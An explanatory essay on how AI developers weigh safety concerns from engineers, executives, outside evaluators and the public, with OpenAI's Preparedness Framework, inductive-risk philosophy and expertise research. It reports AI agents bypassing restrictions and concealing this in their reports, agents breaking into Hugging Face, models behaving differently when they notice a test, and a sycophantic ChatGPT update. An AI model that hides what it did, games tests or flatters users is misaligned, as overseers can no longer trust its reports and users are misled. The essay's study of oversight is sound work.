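# Whose safety concerns should count at AI developers: technical expertise, seniority and outside input

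## Who raises safety concerns at an AI developer and who decides

A handful of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable AI models and sell access to them. Before a company trains such a model further, lets its own staff work with it or releases it to customers, someone has to judge whether that is safe enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

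A safety concern is a claim that training, using or releasing an AI system risks serious harm. Engineers, chief executives, outside testers and people who have never worked at an AI company all raise such concerns, and they often disagree. Should a warning from the people who build and test a system count for more than the views of everyone else, and if so, how much more?

In a hypothetical case, a developer has finished a new agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own. The company plans to sell it to hospitals, town councils and other organisations to maintain their computer systems. An engineer who spent weeks testing the agent says it is not safe to release. In several runs, it bypassed a restriction and left this out of its report on the work. Three executives have read a summary of her findings and think the agent is safe enough with the safeguards already planned. An outside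 evaluator who ran his own tests agrees with the executives. Nobody has asked the patients and residents whose records are on those systems.

Four of the five favor release, though they would give different probabilities of serious harm. A head count doesn't account for what each of them was in a position to know, and it leaves out the people who would be hurt.

### The decisions at stake

Public release is the most visible decision, but not the only one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (when employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage.

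A model can do damage before anyone has released it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents using an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a software company. Two months later, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of those industries.

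The decision to continue developing a model, or to let employees use it, depends on how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's account of how it meets Californian and European law, requires staff to write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and to name foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. This would be useful in the invented case, because the executives would have to say in advance what would show that the engineer was right.

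The decision to release a model is seldom a plain yes or no, because the developer can also choose which safeguards to apply. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that its Astra model could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It responded with stronger safeguards for the release, and it held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, altogether. So an engineer who calls a model "unsafe" may mean that nobody should have it, that fewer customers should, or that it needs a better monitor. She and the executives could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about which safeguards it needs.

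A company can also pause training. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI stopped one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026 and kept its largest planned run on hold. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, says in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people cannot proceed with their work until the training runs meet the new requirements, however long that takes.

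### What each group sees

The engineer belongs to the technical staff, the engineers and researchers (including safety researchers) who build, test or study a developer's systems. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how such staff work directly with the model ("alignment" means, roughly, that a model behaves as its makers intend). They run evals, which are fixed sets of tasks with defined criteria, on successive generations of models. The evals for GPT-6.2 include tests of whether an agent bypasses an explicit denial and whether it conceals an obstacle that kept it from finishing a task. Staff also track warning flags throughout training, watch how the model behaves in real use, and use AI agents to try to provoke it into misbehaving.

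The engineer cannot tell from any of this how her agent will behave in a hospital. Models can notice that they are in a test. OpenAI found that models that do a lot of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test instead of the task) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. This is surprising, because one would expect a model that notices a test to behave better in it and so look safer than it is. The engineer's test may therefore have caused the behaviour she saw. But models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the executives cannot simply dismiss her results. This is one company's finding about its own models, and it may not apply to others.

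The chief executive and the senior managers who decide on training and release will usually have read about the test runs without going through them. But they see the company as a whole, including its finances, its legal duties, what rivals are doing and what other teams have found. Reports of trouble also reach a company by many routes. The OpenAI governance framework lists automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press, and an engineer on one team is unlikely to follow them all. An executive might know that another team has already built a safeguard against the behaviour the engineer saw.

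Executives have a broad view of the company, but they also have interests beyond safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general alleged that 80 incidents showed a loss of control and that the company's culture put growth and rapid development before safety. These are a plaintiff's allegations, not findings, but they describe the pressure that makes people wary of leaving safety decisions to executives.

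An outside expert is a person or organization with relevant knowledge that the developer does not employ. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, now has agreements to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff can compare the two in a way that employees of either cannot. How much they see depends on the company. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with researchers for one study, and that METR concluded Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. At OpenAI, critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complain that only two of its four outside assessors seem free to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such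 arrangements and that it expects to deepen them. In the invented case, it matters whether the evaluator saw the engineer's runs, because if he did not, he and the engineer based their judgments of "safe" and "unsafe" on different evidence.

How freely staff may talk to outsiders is disputed. In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, alleged that the company had punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers. Korbak had been the technical contact for an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him, and only orally, was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI denies all this. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing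 three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says that the three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company has kept the details largely private, and an outsider cannot tell who is right. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the researchers also wrote that the affair had left former colleagues afraid to speak. If that is true, fewer warnings like the engineer's will reach the people who decide.

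The last group is the affected public, who live with a system's risks and benefits and see its effects in daily life but have no role in making it. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, Edinburgh professors who work on the ethics and design of data systems, give two examples from older technologies. Car engineers designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and women died in crashes at much higher rates. The makers of pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, failed to ensure accuracy on darker skin, and the devices routinely missed dangerously low oxygen levels during the COVID pandemic.

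These cases show that people with deep technical knowledge can miss a danger to people unlike themselves. But a physician or a human factors specialist might have caught both faults, and much of what Vallor and Luger ask for is a wider range of experts. The case for giving the public a say needs a further argument.

Developers do hear from the public, but mostly after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's governance framework mentions feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments when it describes how the company identifies risks. It mentions users later, under incident detection, where they can report problems through support tickets and reporting forms. The patients in the invented case could therefore report the problem once their appointments had disappeared.

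### Expertise, rank and outside input overlap

Technical expertise is the knowledge of how AI systems work and fail that people gain by building, testing or studying them. Seniority is rank, which brings authority over budgets, staff and decisions. Outside input is the judgment of anyone the developer does not employ. These categories overlap in practice, since an executive or an outsider may also have technical expertise.

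Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who spoke for the company about its stricter safety rules in August, has both rank and technical knowledge. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, leads much of its safety work and wrote that many of METR's conclusions about the company matched his own. If one of the three executives in the invented case had a similar background, the disagreement would be between two technical people rather than between an engineer and three managers. The engineer would have spent weeks on the test results, and the executive would have longer experience in the field.

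A safety researcher may not have built the system she warns about. Working on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave Balesni and Korbak close knowledge of what the agents had done, which is different from knowing how to train an agent. Some dangers call for expertise in other fields. The OpenAI Preparedness Framework lets the company's safety advisers seek opinions from specialists, in biological risk for example, who need not be AI experts. A virologist may be a better judge of whether a model's answer would help someone make a pathogen.

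Some outside evaluators also have insider access. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and internal tools at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Warnings come from executives as well as staff. Over a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for slower development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for much the same thing in September.

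### Four answers

One answer is to defer to the technical staff who build AI systems. Brookings' *Researchers United*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that these staff are closest to the technology, so they know which fixes will help and which will backfire, and they may spot flaws before leaders do. They also have less ego at stake than leaders in changing their minds and less reason to push up the share price whatever the consequences. On this view, an engineer's warning should carry the most weight, and the release should probably wait.

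Much of the commentary is about power. The author argues that very few people can extend what the best models do, that standout researchers earn $5 million a year or more, and that a company cannot risk losing them. Their scarcity explains why executives have to listen to them, but it does not show that they judge danger well, which weakens the argument. The author says that staff at several AI companies confirmed the thrust of the piece, though they might be expected to agree with it. He also grants that perhaps no single employee could stop a release, because leaders control the budgets.

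Others would let accountable executives decide. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision with input from advisers, and the board can reverse it. Somebody must weigh the engineer's finding against everything else the company knows and answer for the result. Executives have shown that they will stop work even when it hurts the company, as OpenAI's did in August, although that was after the attack on Hugging Face. In the invented case, the executives would release the agent.

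A third group would rely on independent outsiders. A developer cannot publish everything about its safety work, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) therefore proposes to give evaluators deep access and have them report what they conclude. The evaluators need expertise and should hold no equity in the company they examine. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In this case the outsider sides with the executives, although people who favour this answer often expect outsiders to be the cautious ones.

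The last answer is to give the public a say. Vallor and Luger ask which technical expert can judge what makes a harm "significant" to you, or who gets to decide that a system is safe enough. Testing can show how often the agent gets round a restriction, but not how often is too often for a patient who gains little from the product. Opinion polls offer only a rough guide. An AP-NORC poll cited by CBS News found that almost two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too quickly, but that is a view about the pace of a whole industry. The company has not asked the patients and residents about this particular agent, so their views on it are unknown.

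## What it means to give a concern more weight

Each of the four answers would give somebody's view more weight. That can mean the company believes the person or gives them power over what it does, and an argument for one is not necessarily an argument for the other.

Evidential weight is how much a person's judgment should change a decision-maker's estimate of the risk, while decision weight is how much formal power the person has over the outcome. A witness in a criminal trial may convince everyone but has no vote on the verdict. Only the jurors vote, and the lawyers accepted them partly because they knew nothing about the case.

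### Believing the engineer without giving her a vote

Made-up numbers can illustrate evidential weight in the invented case. Suppose the chief executive, one of the three executives, thinks before reading about the tests that there is a 2% chance the agent will cause a serious failure at a customer within a year. He then reads the engineer's warning. Suppose also that engineers in her position warn about 80% of the agents that would cause such a failure and about 10% of those that would not. Her warning is therefore eight times as likely if the agent would cause a failure as if it would not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, he multiplies his original odds of a failure by eight, which raises his estimate from 2% to about 14%.

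The outside evaluator's favourable report lowers the estimate again. If evaluators like him clear 90% of safe agents and 36% of dangerous ones, the odds that the agent is dangerous fall by a factor of 2.5, and the probability falls to about 6%. This assumes that his errors are independent of hers, which they may not be. The other two executives' opinions add very little information, because they have read the same summary as the chief executive. They would add more if those executives knew something he did not, such as a safeguard that another team had built.

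On these numbers, the engineer has more evidential weight than anyone else involved. The chief executive now thinks the agent is three times as dangerous as he did at the start, and he may well hold back the release. The engineer has had no vote, and one would have done her little good because she would have lost four to one.

The same person's judgment can deserve a lot of weight as evidence on one subject and very little on another. The engineer's opinion on whether hospitals would buy a rival's agent instead, for example, should carry little weight. Her warning would also stop being evidence of danger if she objected to every agent she tested, because she would then be just as likely to warn about a safe agent as a dangerous one.

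But all this describes how far the warning *should* move the chief executive, and nothing forces him to work that out. The best reason to give technical staff some decision weight is that an executive with a product to sell has an incentive to discount a warning, and may do so however good the evidence is.

### From a hearing to a veto

A concern can have different degrees of weight in a decision. The lowest is a right to be heard, which lets an engineer present her finding to the decision-maker, who may then ignore it. Under the OpenAI Preparedness Framework, any employee can raise concerns about violations of the policy or about how the company implements it, and the company commits to investigating reported violations. This helps an engineer who thinks someone skipped a test more than one who thinks everyone followed the rules and still reached the wrong answer.

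If an employee who raises a concern has a right to a reasoned answer, the decision-maker must also explain why he is going ahead despite her concern. He can still overrule her, but other people may read his reason later, perhaps after an accident. OpenAI's rules partly meet this standard. The company documents the reasoning of its safety advisers, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisers' recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. An employee can therefore learn what the advisers concluded, but nobody has to answer her own argument, as they would under the formal dissent channels that some other industries use.

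A concern can also shift the burden of proof. The people who want to release the agent then have to show that it is safe enough, whereas normally the engineer would have to show that it is dangerous. If neither side can, the release waits. OpenAI's governance framework contains a version of this. The company has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence, so uncertainty counts in favour of stronger safeguards.

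Shifting the burden of proof would help the engineer more than giving her a vote. She could lose an argument four to one and still change what the other four must prove. Deciding what should trigger the shift is hard. If any employee's objection were enough, the company would spend its time trying to prove that dangers don't exist. Requiring conclusive evidence would delay the shift until it was too late to matter. A documented test result that another team can reproduce seems a sensible trigger, although it would miss dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for.

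A vote gives the engineer a share in the decision itself, and its power depends on the voting rule. Hers is one vote of five under a simple majority, but it becomes a veto if the decision must be unanimous. Votes also convey evidence crudely, since hers counts the same whether she is 51% or 99% sure that the agent is dangerous.

An engineer with a veto can stop a release alone. This is the surest protection against executives who will not listen, but the risk of blocking a safe release rises quickly as more people hold a veto. If each of 50 engineers has a veto and an independent 2% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe agent, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, compared with 2% for a single veto-holder. Real engineers talk to each other, so their mistakes are not independent and the true figure would be lower, but the risk is still a good reason to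 give a veto to one office, if at all, and not to everyone who knows the system well. A veto can also be temporary, for example letting the engineer stop a release for two weeks while the board looks at her finding.

### How likely is the harm, and how much risk is acceptable?

The question of whether a system is safe has two parts. The first is how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The second is how much risk is acceptable, given what the system is good for and who would get hurt.

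Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026, separates his estimate of a risk from his judgment of whether it is acceptable. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimates a 4% risk over the next year, and a 15% risk over the next three years, that rapidly improving AI leads to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control. He says these numbers are his subjective beliefs and do not come from a model that produces precise or stable estimates. Separately, he writes that the industry is not on track to bring the risk down to "an acceptable level", but he gives no number for that level.

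A reader could accept both of Christiano's percentages and still disagree with him about the rest. Someone who expects AI to cure most cancers within ten years might tolerate a 4% risk, while someone who wants nothing from the technology might refuse 0.1%. Christiano's knowledge of how models learn is a reason to take his 4% seriously, but it doesn't settle which of these people is right.

OpenAI's own documents set different thresholds for harm. The Preparedness Framework sets its threshold for deaths and grave injuries in the thousands, while OpenAI's governance framework includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An accident that killed 200 people would meet only the second threshold, and no experiment on a model could show which threshold is correct.

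What counts as acceptable risk can change while the model stays the same. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, provided it first judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and remains more protective than the rival. Technical staff can study whether the change would add to the world's total risk, which is a factual question. Engineers have no special authority on the separate question of whether a rival's carelessness is a good reason to risk other people's lives. A chief executive has no special authority on it either, but gets to decide because of his position.

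This suggests that, in the invented case, the engineer and the evaluator would estimate how likely a failure is, and somebody else would decide what likelihood is too high. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether these two judgments can be separated.

### The argument from inductive risk

Richard Rudner argued in his 1953 paper *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists make value judgments in the course of doing science. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. The evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner pointed out that anyone would demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.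 Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release an AI agent. Let *p* be the probability that the agent would cause a serious failure, *L* the loss from that failure, and *B* the benefit customers would lose if the company held back an agent that would have been fine. Releasing the agent has an expected loss of *pL*, and holding it back has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*, so releasing is better only when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*).

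If a failure would be 9 times as bad as losing a good product, the company should release the agent when the probability of failure is below 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1%. The chief executive's estimate of 6% falls between these cut-offs, so he can call the agent safe enough and the engineer can call it unsafe even if they agree on every test result. A patient whose surgery depends on those computers may set *L*, the ratio of the two harms, higher than either of them.

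Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He argued that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the choice to whoever has to act on it. His example was a batch of vaccine that might contain live polio virus. The probability that the batch is free of the virus is the same whether it is meant for children or animals, but we should require a much higher probability before giving it to children. A scientist who "accepts" the batch can't know which use she is accepting it for. The engineer has the same problem, since a town library and an intensive care unit could both buy her agent. On Jeffrey's view, she should report only the figure of 6%.

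Rudner anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who announces a probability of 6% is accepting a hypothesis about the probability, and must again decide that she has enough evidence for it. Jeffrey could answer that having a degree of belief is not the same as accepting a claim about it, and logically he seems to be right. But his view has a more practical problem, which Heather Douglas explained best.

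In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas used studies of dioxins, a family of toxic chemicals, to examine the choices that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. In one example, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver at different times reported different numbers of tumours, because some of the slides were borderline. Classifying every borderline slide as a tumour will make the chemical look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while classifying them all as harmless may leave people exposed. Pathologists have to choose how to classify these slides, and the probability that reaches the regulator already reflects their choice.

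The engineer has borderline cases too. Suppose she ran the agent 400 times. In 8 runs it plainly hid that it had bypassed a restriction, and in another 20 its report was so vague that a reader might have missed the bypass. The rate of concealment is 2% if she leaves out the vague reports and 7% if she includes them. She may reasonably include them because she is thinking of the hospitals, and an executive who wants to ship the agent may just as reasonably ask her to leave them out.

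Jeffrey's division of labour is still worth having, even if nobody can carry it out perfectly. The engineer can report both rates and explain how she sorted the runs. The executives can set the acceptable rate before they see hers, or a public body could set a threshold for everyone. Other people can then see and challenge most of the value judgment, but not all of it. A company that gives great evidential weight to its technical staff therefore also gives them some say over how much risk is acceptable, even if it doesn't intend to.

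### OpenAI's rules, step by step

The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gives the most detailed public account of how OpenAI makes such decisions. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release and concentrates on three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An agent that gets round restrictions and leaves this out of its reports would belong under "Undermining Safeguards", which OpenAI lists as a subject for research. That category affects a release only if the model is also highly capable in one of the three main areas. If the agent were only moderately good at hacking, the engineer's finding might not count under these rules.

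Suppose it does count. Staff run automated tests, for which the company has chosen in advance the scores that suggest danger. They put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with any noteworthy observations that affect how to interpret them, which could include the engineer's finding. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, who decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or whether they need deeper research first.

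If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, the protection against each, how well it works and how much risk is left. The advisers can recommend release if they are confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Otherwise they can ask for more evidence or better safeguards, and they aim to keep their requests as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. Rudner's problem arises here because "confident" and "sufficiently" both depend on how bad a mistake would be, so the advisers are judging the likelihood and the acceptability of harm together.

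The advisers only make recommendations. The chief executive or his delegate makes the final decision, accepts any remaining risk, and can decide without them. OpenAI specifies that the advisers have no power to "filibuster". Company leadership appoints the advisers and their chair for renewable one-year terms. The chair makes any final decision for the group, so its members have no guaranteed vote.

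Most of this has sensible reasons behind it. Advisers who could delay a decision forever would have a veto without having to defend it, and a company needs one person who answers for the result. The appointments are the weak point, because an adviser who expects the chief executive to decide next year whether she keeps her seat has a reason to hold back some objections. That doesn't mean any adviser has done so, but a longer term, or appointment by the board, would remove the temptation with few drawbacks.

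OpenAI's board is above the chief executive and may reverse a decision or order a different course. It works through its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that this would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversees major model releases.

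Press reports sometimes make the committee sound more powerful than it is on paper. Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, for instance, says it has the last word on whether OpenAI releases a model. This is true in the sense that nobody in the framework can overrule the board. But although the committee can reverse a release decision, releases don't need its approval. A release therefore goes ahead unless the members step in, rather than waiting until they are satisfied, and they can step in only if they have heard about the problem in time.

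### Changes at OpenAI in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. In August it announced a rewrite, saying that the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Under the most concrete new requirement, automated classifiers now check every token (a word or piece of a word) that the most capable models process during reinforcement learning, and they are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI had not been running this monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, its chief scientist said, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

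That was a mistake about likelihood, and technical people made it too. It is a reason not to treat an insider's "this is safe" as conclusive, though it doesn't show that executives would have judged the model better. An insider's reassurance need not be given the same weight as an insider's warning.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for the framework yet. On 1 September, two weeks after announcing the rewrite, it used the existing threshold to place its Astra model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. In the 2025 text, OpenAI had said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and that it would halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI discussed the necessary safeguards in its post about Astra, so it may have met the condition about halting,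 but it seems not to have updated the framework first, as it had expected to.

OpenAI's account of its practice in November 2026 doesn't make clear who must consult whom. The company writes that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. Under the 2025 rules, the group reviews every release the framework covers. The full text of the new rules would show whether "may" is loose wording in a blog post or means that some decisions now bypass the advisers.

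In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that did much of this work, Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denies this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, quotes a spokesperson who says the team still exists, with research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement who all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree that senior staff inside existing teams are now responsible for the separate subjects.

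Whether that amounts to disbanding a team is partly a question of words, and it matters less than the effect on warnings. Specialists who sit with the people building the systems may find problems sooner. But Constantin argues that no single team now sees the whole picture, and some dangers appear only when somebody puts two findings together, such as a system's skill at hacking and its tendency to hide things. The Safety Advisory Group could still make that connection if both findings reach it.

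Christiano's appointment gave a technical expert more weight in decisions than anything else OpenAI did that year. He worked at the company from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training. He is now a full member of the foundation's board and of its Safety and Security Committee. According to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026), he also attends the board of OpenAI Group, which the foundation oversees, as an observer without a vote. He therefore shares in the power to reverse a release as a member of the foundation's board, but has only a right to be heard on the Group's board.

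Cadena 3 reports that he will keep advising the US government, where he has worked on testing frontier models, but will stay out of model evaluations and matters concerning OpenAI. The government therefore loses some of his expertise on the subject he knows best.

### Rules at other developers

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision on whether to release a model to the chief executive together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy. On the natural reading, both had to agree, which would have given the Responsible Scaling Officer something close to a veto. Before releasing a model, they had to send the board their decision, the report behind it and any feedback from staff or outsiders. The same papers went to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps to choose its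 directors. Anthropic has since replaced that version of the policy.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 gave more power to committees. When a model came close to a dangerous capability, company councils such as the AGI Safety Council had to review and approve the plan for dealing with it. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, called for a multidisciplinary review of the remaining risk where needed and left approval to a leadership team.

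| Developer and date of rules | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | Staff and outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, through its general powers; it and the trust see the decision first |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Safety and technical teams | Company councils | Not specified |
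| Meta, February 2025 | Multidisciplinary reviewers | Leadership team | Not specified |

None of these rules weights input by expertise. The companies choose advisers for what they know, but decision-makers may then give each opinion as much or as little weight as they like. OpenAI's advisers may seek specialist opinions but don't have to, and those opinions form only one part of the evidence. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company also planned a "Frontier Risk Council", an advisory group that would bring experienced cyber defenders into close contact with its teams. As advisers, its members would have a right to be heard on the subject they know best.

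## What technical expertise qualifies someone to judge

The argument for deferring to technical staff has three premises: the people who build an AI system know it best, knowing a system makes someone a better judge of its risks, and better judges should count for more. If all three are true, the chief executive in the invented case should give the engineer's warning more weight than anyone else's view.

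People who study AI researchers often take the first two premises for granted. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, write that researchers, "being close to the technology", are well placed to point out new risks. They surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019, and 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. But the survey recorded researchers' opinions and didn't test whether they were good at spotting risks. The researchers also rated the alignment of AI with human values as less important than the American public had a year earlier. We can't tell from their closeness to the technology whether they knew something reassuring or had missed something the public noticed.

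### Do builders know the system best?

The people who train a model know what data it learned from, what behaviour the training rewarded and what went wrong along the way. An outsider can't learn most of this by using the finished product.

Engineers choose what to reward in a model and find out afterwards what it has learned, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using customers' feedback and the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused this behaviour. Someone who thoroughly understood any one of those changes could still have failed to predict the flattery.

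*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) distinguishes "contributory expertise", the ability to add to a field's work, from "interactional expertise", enough knowledge to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do that work. Collins and Evans, both sociologists, drew the distinction from their own trade, since a sociologist who spends years among physicists can learn to discuss their experiments without being able to run one. In the invented case, the engineer has contributory expertise in testing agents. A policy adviser who talks to engineers every day might ask her excellent questions about her test runs, but couldn't have done them himself.

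Executives may have what Collins and Evans call "referred expertise", which comes from having done technical work in a related field. Their example is the management of large physics projects. One scientist complained that after two years his project manager still didn't understand what detecting gravitational waves involved. A manager replied that overseeing the whole project was, if anything, more technical than working in the lab. Collins and Evans think experience in a neighbouring science helps such managers. An executive who used to train models is therefore a better judge of the engineer's finding than one who came from sales, though neither has tested this agent.

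Collins and Evans argue that scientists have no more authority than any other citizen on technical questions outside their own specialism. They also argue that some people without credentials have expertise from experience, like the sheep farmers in one of their examples. On this view, if someone at an AI company has spent weeks testing an agent, the testing is a good reason to defer to her about that agent, but her job at the company is a poor one.

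They also point out that people slightly removed from a scientific dispute tend to become certain sooner than those directly involved, because they learn about it from condensed versions. The three executives read a summary, so they may feel surer that the agent is safe than they would if they had watched the 28 runs in which it hid, or may have hidden, what it had done.

This account works best in fields like gravitational-wave physics, where everyone agrees who the specialists are. Collins and Evans admit that even there, their view rests partly on a preference for a society that lets specialists settle such questions. In AI safety, people disagree about who the specialists are. The person who trained a model and the person who got it to misbehave could both qualify, and they know different things.

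### Building, breaking, knowing the victim, forecasting

People use "technical expertise" for at least four skills. One is building models, which includes making them learn faster or solve harder problems. This skill helps a great deal in explaining a failure once somebody has found it, but it doesn't necessarily help in finding it.

People who don't build models can still be skilled at finding their failures. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes the work of Gretchen Krueger, who did policy research at OpenAI before ChatGPT existed. She was alarmed that people were trusting the company's language model when they were vulnerable, so she tested it with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes replied with disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the reporters that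 some of the later harm to users had been foreseen.

Judging how bad a failure would be takes knowledge of the field where the harm occurs, such as biology, computer security or mental health. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that ChatGPT could cause serious problems for "a very small percentage" of users in fragile states. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company might be understating the risk. The people most vulnerable to a chatbot's constant agreement include those prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population. OpenAI later found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 people. That figure leaves out people who might be vulnerable but haven't shown signs of trouble, and a model designer who had only that figure might never think to ask about them.

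The fourth skill is forecasting, which means turning this knowledge into roughly accurate probabilities. An excellent tester may know exactly how an agent evaded a restriction but have no idea whether the chance of a serious accident within a year is 1% or 20%.

### When a gut feeling deserves trust

Experts can't put some of what they know into words. Daniel Kahneman, who spent his career documenting errors in human judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters make good decisions quickly, spent several years trying to work out when to trust such intuitions. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets two conditions for that trust. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the expert must have had a proper chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

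Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it, but they couldn't explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and identified the cues they were using. Some of these cues weren't yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Long-term political forecasting meets neither. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked experts' predictions for years and found that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

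An engineer who tests agents watches hundreds of runs and often finds out within minutes whether the agent did what it reported, so she could learn to sense reliably when a run is going wrong. She can't learn to judge the likelihood of a catastrophe in the same way, because there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. The systems also change from one generation to the next, which may make the cues she has learned useless.

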